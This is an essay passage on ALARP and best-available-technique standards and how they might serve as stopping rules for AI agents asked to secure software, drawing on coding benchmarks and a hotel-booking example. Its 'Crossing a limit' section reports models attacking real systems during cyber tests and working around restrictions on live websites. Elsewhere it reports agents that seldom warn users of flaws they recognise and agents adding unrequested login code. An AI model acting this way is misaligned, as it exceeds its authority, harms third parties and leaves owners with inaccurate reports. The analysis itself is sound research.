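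Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, is a similar case. In 1974, after workers at a Kentucky factory had died of a rare liver cancer, OSHA lowered the permitted level in workplace air from 500 parts per million to 1. The industry predicted that the new limit would ruin it, but firms enclosed their equipment and found ways to recover the gas that had been escaping. A later study for Congress put the cost at about a quarter of what OSHA's consultants had forecast. B.F. Goodrich, which owned the Kentucky factory, sold licences for its recovery process.

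Rules meant to force new technology can also fail. In 1990 California required zero-emission cars to make up 2% of large manufacturers' sales there in 1998. Batteries did not improve fast enough, and the state dropped that target in 1996.

None of these standards was a BAT rule in the European sense, because a technique that nobody has yet made work is not "available". ALARP can't force invention either, since an owner can't practicably fit a device that doesn't exist. Both rules spread good methods after someone else has had a reason to develop them.

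The incentives in a standard also affect what engineers invent. The economist David Popp examined patents for the scrubbers that remove sulphur dioxide. Before 1990, American rules required new coal plants to remove up to 90% of the gas, and inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing it. After Congress introduced tradable permits, every extra tonne removed was worth money, and new scrubbers began to remove more.

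### What moves a standard

Whether a standard tightens or stays the same depends largely on what happens when nobody acts. In nuclear licensing, a stricter demand takes effect unless the owner contests it, while a national effluent limit stays in force until officials revise it. The burden on the regulator also matters. An inspector can ask for a filter without paying for it, but an agency that revises a limit for a whole industry must spend years gathering data and defending the result in court.

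Either kind of rule can have these features. America's top-down air permits are a BAT rule, but each new permit can raise the benchmark, as each new reactor can under ALARP in Britain. Officials could make a national limit tighten by default by having it expire after ten years unless they renewed it with fresh data. Nuclear regulators could record why each owner adopted a measure and refuse to treat it as good practice if the owner adopted it only to avoid an argument.

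ONR could test how strong the nuclear ratchet is by listing the measures that became good practice over the past twenty years, with the cost of each and the risk it removed. If the cost per expected death avoided rose steadily while the measures got no cheaper, Fingleton is right. The new British and American rules will be another test. If firms spend less and doses stay where they are, much of the old effort was wasted. If doses rise towards the new levels, inspectors' questions were keeping doses down more than critics thought, and regulators can compare the added harm with the money saved.

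Outdated limits are easier to detect, because plants already report their emissions. If most of an industry emits less than half of what its permits allow, the limit probably no longer requires anyone to improve. Regulators could also check whether reported emissions rise before each review of a standard and fall afterwards, which would suggest that firms are hiding how well they can perform.

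## What AI agents do when told to make software secure

An AI agent often has only the wording of its instruction to go on, whereas a factory owner who is unsure how much protection is enough can read the guidance or ask an inspector. "Write secure code" sets a goal and leaves the agent to work out what it requires, much as ALARP does for a duty-holder. A list of weaknesses to avoid is closer to a BAT rule, because someone else has already decided what to require. Researchers have compared both kinds of instruction with prompts that don't mention security.

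Most of these experiments run two sets of hidden tests on the agent's code. Functional tests check that the program does its job, and security tests check that it withstands attacks. The most useful figure is the share of programs that pass both, since a program that does nothing would pass every security test.

### One sentence about security

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, an AI agent had to rewrite the part of a program that had contained the vulnerability, using a description of what the program should do. Six leading models wrote working code in 74% to 91% of tasks, but the code was both working and secure in only 16% to 25%.

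The researchers then repeated the tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Working, no instruction | Working, with the sentence | Working and secure, no instruction | Working and secure, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
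| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four models, the sentence raised the share of working and secure code by 16 to 22 points with almost no loss of function. So by default, these agents did much less for security than they could have. Even with the sentence, they failed more than half the tasks.

The three models that improved reached about 50% on memory errors and unsafe file paths, but stayed near the bottom on information leaks. Preventing a leak often depends on a policy that isn't in the description, such as which data a particular user may see, and the agents in this experiment had no client to ask.

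Models that worked longer did not always secure more tasks. In the runs without the extra sentence, Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps and secured the most tasks, while three other models took about twice as many steps and secured fewer.

The gain can be much smaller where an agent already writes fairly secure code. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, tested the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 48 short tasks. A general security instruction raised the share of secure programs from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that were both secure and working rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%.

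Agents also take their standard from the code around them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write the missing part. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check and one in which it did not. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time when the similar code was safe and 42% when it was unsafe. A general security reminder raised these figures to 100% and 68%. The agent behaved as if it had accepted the project's existing code as relevant good practice without checking whether it was secure.

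Ignorance only partly explains these flaws. When the researchers asked three agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. Yet they rarely warned the user when they finished the job. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 12% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found that models answered questions about secure coding well but often failed to apply the principles in their programs. A separate review step might therefore help more than a stronger adjective in the instruction.

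### A list of specific weaknesses

The most direct comparison of a general instruction with a specific one used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 requests for new features in real Python projects. Human programmers had once built each of these features insecurely. The researchers tried three instructions:

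| Instruction | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| A general reminder about security | 106 tasks (57.0%) | 22 tasks (11.8%) |
| Choose the likely weaknesses from a list, then avoid them | 93 tasks (50.0%) | 27 tasks (14.5%) |
| Avoid the exact weakness that the task tests | 103 tasks (55.4%) | 28 tasks (15.1%) |

Naming the exact weakness produced six more secure solutions and three fewer working ones, a small gain from information that a real user would seldom have. When the agent chose from the list, it picked about seven weaknesses per task, although most tasks had only one. It still often missed the right one. It also produced 13 fewer working solutions, possibly because it concentrated on security and neglected the feature.

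In BaxBench, another benchmark from 2025, models write the part of a web application that runs on the server. About half of the working programs in its original tests were open to attack, and a general security reminder helped reasoning models but not others. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three small runs of 28 BaxBench tasks each. With no reminder, attacks succeeded against 22 of the 68 programs that went through all the security tests (32%). They succeeded against 9 of 59 (15%) with a list written to match those tests, and 9 of 53 (17%) with requirements drawn from a general catalogue. The numbers are small, but it is encouraging for anyone who wants to give agents a published baseline that the catalogue did nearly as well as the tailored list.

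Al Mamun and Uddin also tested a general instruction combined with a list of five likely weaknesses, which a program picked for each task from a public catalogue. Averaged over four open models and 119 tasks, the share of secure programs rose from 54% to 70%, while the share that worked fell from 73% to 70%. The share that were both secure and working rose from 52% to 62%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved on all three measures.

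In one of Al Mamun and Uddin's examples, a model had to store a user's language preferences in a web header without letting an attacker insert extra lines. Its code blocked the attack but also rejected any request that listed more than one language, which many ordinary browsers send. Their own system gives the agent the list of weaknesses and tests its code for security and function before accepting a repair. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 92% of programs passed both of the benchmark's tests, compared with 87% when the agent had only the instruction and the list.

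*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) goes further and describes a consensus that prompts naming specific weaknesses consistently beat general ones. In the results it cites, telling the model to act as a security-conscious programmer reduced vulnerabilities by up to 56%, and detailed guidance on particular weaknesses reduced them by up to 94.5%. But these results come from separate studies of different models, and a count of vulnerabilities doesn't show whether the programs still worked.

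A specific list probably works somewhat better than a general instruction on the weaknesses it covers. The advantage was small in the one experiment that compared them directly, and none of the 2026 experiments compared all three conditions (no instruction, a general instruction and a list) with a current agent on the same tasks. A list should help most with the unstated policies that agents miss when given only a general reminder, but this also needs testing.

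### Logins for applications without users

A list can also make an agent do too much. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each build 100 web applications twice. The second time, the instructions included a fixed paragraph of mandatory requirements based on the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of web security risks.

With the list, security scanners reported 35% fewer problems per application, and serious findings in the agents' own code fell from 103 to 54. But the agents also declared roughly six outside software packages per application instead of three, and serious warnings about known flaws in those packages rose from 198 to 344. The typical build time rose from 180 to 350 seconds for Claude Code and from 129 to 168 for Codex.

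Some of the extra software had no purpose. Twenty of the specifications described applications with no users, accounts or logins. Of the 38 applications that Andročec could compare, the agents added login or session software to 17 without the list and 36 with it. The list included instructions to hash passwords and protect sessions, which the agents apparently took as an order to build something that had passwords and sessions.

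The waste resembles that at the factory on the moor, and it may be worse, because unnecessary login software can itself have flaws. Andročec recommends limiting the requirements to what the application needs, and naming the packages to use as well as the protections. Among the applications that needed certain kinds of package, the 12 in which the agent happened to choose simpler alternatives had no serious package warnings, while the other 67 all had at least one. This result is only suggestive, because the group was small and the packages weren't assigned at random.

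The experiment doesn't show whether a list causes more excess than a general instruction, because no agent received "write secure code" alone. The longer prompt may itself have led the agents to build more. Scanners report possible problems, many of which no attacker could exploit. Andročec checked that the applications started but did not test every feature.

### Crossing a limit

An agent that builds unnecessary login software has misjudged how much to build. In several cases that developers have disclosed, agents did something more serious and acted on systems they had no permission to touch. These are single incidents, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

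In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model put malicious software in a public package repository, another attacked third parties' systems, and a third attacked a company's website in four runs.

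The testers had told these models to attack something, so in a sense the models did their assigned task on the wrong target. Anthropic calls the behaviour misaligned, but notes that the models pursued only the exercise, did not hide their actions, and in some cases tried to stop. The false briefing only partly explains the behaviour. When Anthropic altered the record of one incident to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still went ahead, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely.

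Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is ordering a cyberattack. That is plausible for most work but less reassuring for security work, because a common way to test a system's security is to attack it, and the agent then has to know which systems belong to the client.

Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes further cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

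These incidents are evidence about how agents treat limits in general. None of them began with an instruction to make something secure, so the evidence about how agents interpret such an instruction comes from the coding experiments.

### The developers' written rules

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, an agent should have an agreed scope before starting long or consequential work. The scope covers the goals, the acceptable side effects (including time and money), the tools the agent may use, and when it must stop and ask. It also includes a time limit, after which the agent must stop unless the user renews it. Within the scope, the agent should keep the task from growing and prefer steps that are easy to reverse.

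Such an agreement would answer many of the questions that a request like "make this secure" leaves open. But a user who types one line and leaves hasn't agreed to any of its terms, so the agent has to infer the scope or ask.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, leaves more to judgement. Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and respect preferences that the user would take for granted, such as keeping the same programming language. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug, it should point out any others it notices but not necessarily fix them. This favours telling the user about a weak login system over rebuilding it unasked.

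The constitution also covers obstacles like those agents met in Anthropic's incidents. Claude should be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard does not apply, and should report that it cannot finish a task rather than bypass a safeguard. Anthropic published this guidance months before releasing Claude Mythos 5, so writing it down was not enough to make the model follow it.

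Neither document specifies how much security is enough within those limits.

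## The two rules as stopping rules for an AI agent

Suppose a small hotel group tells an AI agent to "make our booking service secure". ALARP and BAT each offer a way to decide how much security is enough. Nobody wrote either rule for software agents, so the procedures below are adaptations, not established practice. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects ALARP with AI, but it covers the legal duties the Act imposes before an AI system goes into use.

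### An ALARP procedure

Under ALARP, the agent would work through five steps:

1. Find out what competent teams do to protect a service of this kind, and do it.
2. List further measures that would reduce the remaining risk.
3. For each measure, estimate the yearly loss it would prevent and its full yearly cost to the user, including staff time, lost sales and inconvenience to customers.
4. Carry out the measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.
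5. Record why it left out the others, and stop.

For the third step, suppose attackers have a one-in-five chance each year of getting in through an outdated component, and a break-in would cost £200,000. Updating the components then prevents an expected loss of £40,000 a year.

The second step could go on indefinitely, because an agent can list thousands of further measures where an engineer might list a dozen. The agent can limit the search by estimating the total risk that remains. If the remaining weaknesses together cause an expected loss of £300 a year, and the disproportion factor is 3, no measure that costs more than £900 a year can qualify, even if it eliminates the whole risk. Once the agent has considered the measures likely to cost less than that, it can stop looking. HSE's broadly acceptable band limits the search in a similar way. The agent's estimate may still be too low, because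 it can't include weaknesses the agent hasn't noticed.

The National Coal Board had no such written record in *Edwards*. The record lets the owner check the agent's reasoning and lets a later agent reopen a decision if a measure becomes cheaper.

### A BAT procedure

Under a BAT rule, the agent would have less to work out:

1. Take a recognised security baseline that suits the service.
2. Apply every requirement that is relevant to it.
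3. Record each exception and the reason for it.
4. Stop.

Several bodies publish such baselines. OWASP, the foundation behind the Top 10 list of web risks, also publishes a detailed standard for checking web applications at three levels of strictness. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes controls for whole organisations. Version 8 has 153 safeguards, of which CIS recommends 56 even to small firms with little expertise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has low, moderate and high baselines for government systems.

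A baseline that small firms can meet is closer to ALARP's relevant good practice than to the "best" in BAT. A stricter baseline would copy the defences of the world's most secure booking services, but firms seldom publish those in detail.

Exceptions need limits, or the agent could skip whatever is difficult. European law allows a looser limit only when something about the site makes the cost disproportionate, and an agent could follow the same rule. Exceptions also prevent waste. An agent that could record "no user accounts, so no password rules" would have less reason to add login software to an application without users, as agents did in Andročec's experiment.

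This agent never has to estimate how much damage a break-in would do, and anyone with the list can check its work. But it won't look for protections that aren't on the list.

### Five measures for the booking service

The figures below are invented and cover one year. The input parser reads what customers type and turns it into data. The partner link lets a travel website sell the hotels' rooms directly.

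| Measure | Expected loss prevented | Full cost to the owner | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update outdated components | £40,000 | £500 | 0.01 |
| Add two-factor login | £25,000 | £2,000 | 0.08 |
| Prove the input parser correct | £5,000 | £1,800 | 0.36 |
| Rewrite the login system | £4,000 | £30,000 | 7.5 |
| Remove the partner link | £10,000 | £150,000 | 15 |

The order of the two login measures matters, because rewriting the login system prevents fewer break-ins once customers need a code from their phone as well as a password.

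The agent's own costs are much lower. Rewriting the login system costs £200 in computing, and removing the partner link costs £50. An agent that counts only these costs will do all five.

| Stopping rule | Measures taken | Loss prevented | Full cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent counts only its own cost | All five | £84,000 | £184,300 | −£100,300 |
| ALARP, factor of 3 | First three | £70,000 | £4,300 | +£65,700 |
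| ALARP, factor of 10 | First four | £74,000 | £34,300 | +£39,700 |
| Baseline listing only the first two | First two | £65,000 | £2,500 | +£62,500 |

The agent that counts only its own cost makes the service the most secure and leaves the owner £100,300 worse off. ALARP at a factor of 3 gives the same result here as ordinary cost-benefit analysis. At a factor of 10, the agent also rewrites the login system, at a calculated loss of £26,000.

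The baseline gets most of the benefit without estimating anything, although it leaves out the proof, which would have gained the owner £3,200. An ALARP agent that misjudged the partner link would lose the owner £140,000. So if an agent is poor at estimating costs, a good list may serve the owner better than a calculation. But the result depends on the list. A baseline that also left out two-factor login would lose the owner another £23,000.

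### What the work costs the owner

A human contractor might have quoted £20,000 to rewrite the login system, which is enough to make an owner ask whether the work is necessary. The owner may not ask when an agent can do it for £200. The agent's labour is a tiny part of the cost, and most of the rest is disruption: customers can't log in, staff have to test the new system, and bookings go elsewhere.

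The agent may be unable to see these losses. In the program's code, the partner link might look like an old, insecure connection that nothing else depends on. The £150,000 appears only in the sales records. At a factor of 3, the agent would remove the link if it thought the full cost was below £30,000, so it would have to overlook more than four-fifths of the true cost. It could easily do that by counting staff time and leaving out lost sales. Asking the owner how many bookings come through the link would take a minute.

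Other estimates can be very rough without changing the result. Even if updating the components prevented only 1/200 of the estimated loss, it would still qualify at a factor of 3. Unreliable figures matter less for cheap measures against common attacks than for expensive protection against rare accidents. Rewriting the login system is more sensitive to error, since at a factor of 10 it stops qualifying if the true benefit is just over a quarter lower than the estimate.

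An ALARP agent should therefore focus on measures near the threshold and on those that would change how the business works. It can update components without a long analysis, provided it tests that the service still runs.

### Someone has to choose

The choice between a factor of 3 and a factor of 10 determines whether the owner spends £30,000 on a new login system. Information about the software cannot settle which factor is right. The case for a factor above 1 rests on the risk to other people, here the customers whose addresses and card details attackers might steal.

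One option is to apply the factor only to the customers' share of the loss. Suppose £3,000 of the £4,000 that a new login system would save belongs to customers. At a factor of 10, their share counts as £30,000 and the owner's as £1,000, so the total is £31,000 and the measure narrowly qualifies. If the £4,000 were split equally, the total would be £22,000 and the measure wouldn't qualify. This would let owners take more risk with their own money than with their customers'.

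The agent's developer also has an interest in the answer, because if it charges for computing time, it earns more when its agent uses a high factor and finds more work to do. An owner has the opposite interest, and a low factor leaves the customers with more risk. The law already limits the owner's choice to some extent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires security "appropriate to the risk", taking into account both the "state of the art" and the cost of implementation. It therefore combines elements of both rules, but it sets no factor.

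Choosing a baseline is much the same decision as choosing a factor, since a hotel group that picks OWASP's lowest level accepts more risk than one that picks the highest. It seems sensible for the owner to choose the factor or baseline before the work starts, for the developer to supply a default for owners who have no opinion, and for the agent to report which one it used.

### Permission comes first

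Suppose the agent finds that the partner's server has an outdated component. The booking system holds a password that would let the agent log in and update the component. The work would cost £20 and prevent an expected loss of £15,000 to the hotel group. Judged only by cost and expected loss, it is the best measure available.

The server doesn't belong to the hotel group, though. ALARP and BAT set how far duty-holders must reduce the risks they are responsible for. They don't allow a factory owner to enter a neighbour's property without permission to replace a valve. In Britain, knowingly gaining unauthorised access to a computer is a crime even if the intruder means to help.

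An agent should therefore check that it has permission before it weighs costs against benefits. If it weighed them first, a large enough benefit could seem to justify almost anything. Agents have already worked around restrictions on real websites, and a cost-benefit test would give them a new reason to do so. In this case the agent can tell the owner about the component, and the owner can warn the partner or suspend the link.

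The agent may also lack permission to change some things inside the owner's own systems. A contract may require the hotel group to keep the partner link running, and a request for better security doesn't authorise the agent to break that contract.

### Agents that copy other agents

Software agents could produce a ratchet like the nuclear one, but much faster. Suppose an agent makes the hotel group's customers confirm their email address at every login, which costs £3,000 a year in abandoned bookings and prevents £100 of loss. Another agent, working for a second hotel group, finds the code in a shared template and keeps it. Once 50 hotel groups have used the template, together they lose £150,000 a year in bookings to prevent £5,000 of loss, and nobody has compared the two figures.

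The agents in Sun and colleagues' experiment often copied weak protection from the surrounding code. The same habit could also spread excessive protection, though this is a prediction. An owner in the nuclear industry has to pay for each extra filter, which discourages excess, whereas an agent can add the email check for a few pence.

If the ALARP record separates measures that the test required from those that an agent added for other reasons, later agents could avoid treating the second kind as good practice. When the owner types "make this secure" again a month later, the agent should first use the record to check whether the threat, the cost or the evidence has changed. If none of them has, it should report that there is nothing more to do.

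A published baseline doesn't tighten when agents copy one another, though it is more likely to fall behind.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

An agent that does only what is customary may leave out cheap protection because people still think of it as expensive. Formal verification is a good test of this worry. It means specifying exactly what a program must do and then proving mathematically that it does so for every permitted input. Verifying the 8,700 or so lines of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. At an assumed £100,000 per person-year, that is roughly £230 a line.

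If the hotel group's parser has 500 lines, a proof at that price would have cost about £115,000, or £23,000 a year over five years. That is 4.6 times the loss prevented, so ALARP at a factor of 3 would not have required the proof. At £1,800 a year, ALARP clearly requires it. The old price is probably an overestimate, since the seL4 proof established much more than the parser needs.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) is evidence that prices are falling. In a project with the verification firm Theorem, Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse). All of them were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests programs by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

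The project turned those tests into theorems, which cover *every* input under 64 megabytes instead of only the inputs that somebody tried. For each such input, the program is proved to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and a small, trusted part of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

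The title of Smith's (2026) *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* gives the length of the proofs, which the software engineer Keles (2026) puts at a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Nobody could read that many lines, but nobody has to, because the checker rejects any proof with a mistake in it. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that this makes proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

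Along the way, Anthropic reports, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. That supports the worry about ordinary effort, because these libraries had been through more automatic testing than most software ever gets. But their developers hadn't ignored an easy option, since proofs like these would until recently have needed years of expert work. The belief that such proofs took too much work to be practical had gone out of date.

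An ALARP agent that re-estimates the cost of each measure can notice such a change immediately, while an agent that follows a baseline has to wait until the publisher adds the new method to the list. This is probably the best argument for giving agents an ALARP rule, or at least for having them search briefly for cheap extra measures after completing the baseline. The £1,800 in the example is a guess, and a hotel group without Anthropic's and Theorem's experts might have to pay more.

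### What a proof leaves out

The no-crash proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of one kind of processor with a fixed amount of memory. They cover only the specified entry points. According to EconoTimes, the proofs don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs.

Many serious software flaws never cause a crash. A booking site can run normally while letting a customer read a stranger's booking by changing a number in the web address. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with flaws like this, where software breaks unstated rules about how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect them. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. So a plain request to look for such flaws may be another low-effort measure worth including.

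Proofs can cover more than crashes. In November, Google DeepMind published proofs about the software library behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's agents proved, among other things, that the parties to a conversation can authenticate each other and that stealing today's keys doesn't expose earlier messages. The proofs apply to the library's unmodified machine code. They are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the processor and what the software is supposed to guarantee. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents worked on the proofs by themselves.

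That description is now what most needs human time. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become cheaper, the hard part is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. They write for a company that does verification work, so they have an interest in the argument, but a simple example shows why it is right. If the hotel group's specification allows a departure date before the arrival date, the agent can prove that the parser follows the specification perfectly, and customers can still book a departure three days before their arrival. The cost of the proof should include the time the hotel group's staff spend checking the specification.

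Developers may also use the gain for something other than security. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote entirely in assembly, a low-level language that is fast but hard for people to review. The developers rely on proofs to show that the code is correct and that its running time doesn't reveal secrets, so they can make it as complicated as they like to gain speed. Users get faster code but depend more heavily on the specifications.

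### Other people's time

An agent can also burden people who never asked for its help. Anthropic has used Claude to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and report them to the volunteers and companies that maintain it. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the others may be too recent to have been fixed, and some maintainers may have fixed theirs without telling anyone.

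The queue begins before a report reaches the maintainers. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reported 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in May, of which outside security firms had reviewed 1,900. About 91% of the reviewed candidates were real. Anthropic attributed the backlog to a shortage of people to check the findings.

If a maintainer needs four hours to understand, fix and test each of the 5,087 reported flaws, the work would take more than 20,000 hours, or about twelve years full-time. Much of it is probably worth doing, because attackers can use AI to find the same flaws. But this time is a real burden that the price of running the agent doesn't include.

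The hotel group may have only one developer. An agent that sends that person 200 findings uses up weeks of the group's security effort, possibly on trivial problems. Under ALARP, the agent should include the developer's hours when it weighs each measure against the risk it would reduce, and report the most valuable findings first. A baseline reduces the developer's workload by limiting what the agent looks for.

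### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

European lawmakers faced a similar question about how far to reduce risk when they wrote the AI Act. Article 9 requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, to manage the risks. It applies to those companies and contains no instructions for an agent working on a booking service.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, compared the Commission's and the European Parliament's drafts. The Commission's draft would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", taking into account the state of the art, and did not mention cost. The Parliament's draft would have required the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and would have let providers weigh safety measures against a system's benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino favoured the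 Parliament's version because a provider can always add one more measure and needs to know when to stop.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino's best evidence comes from medical devices, for which European law also used the phrase "as far as possible". An international standard had treated that phrase as roughly equivalent to ALARP. The European Commission objected in 2010, and a revised standard ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. In practice, certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think "state of the art" meant something close to current good practice.

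The Act as adopted in 2024 mixes these approaches. Providers must reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, which resembles a BAT rule without the cost test. But the duty covers only risks that they can "reasonably" mitigate, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". This is closer to ALARP, though the article has no test of gross disproportion. A European standard on AI risk management is meant to supply the practical detail, and defining the acceptable remaining risk is a key task, according to the standards project StandICT.eu.

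The medical device episode suggests a problem with telling an agent to make a booking service "as secure as possible". The agent would still have to stop somewhere, but if the instruction rules out cost as a reason for stopping, the agent may leave its real reason out of its record. The owner then couldn't check whether it had stopped in the right place.
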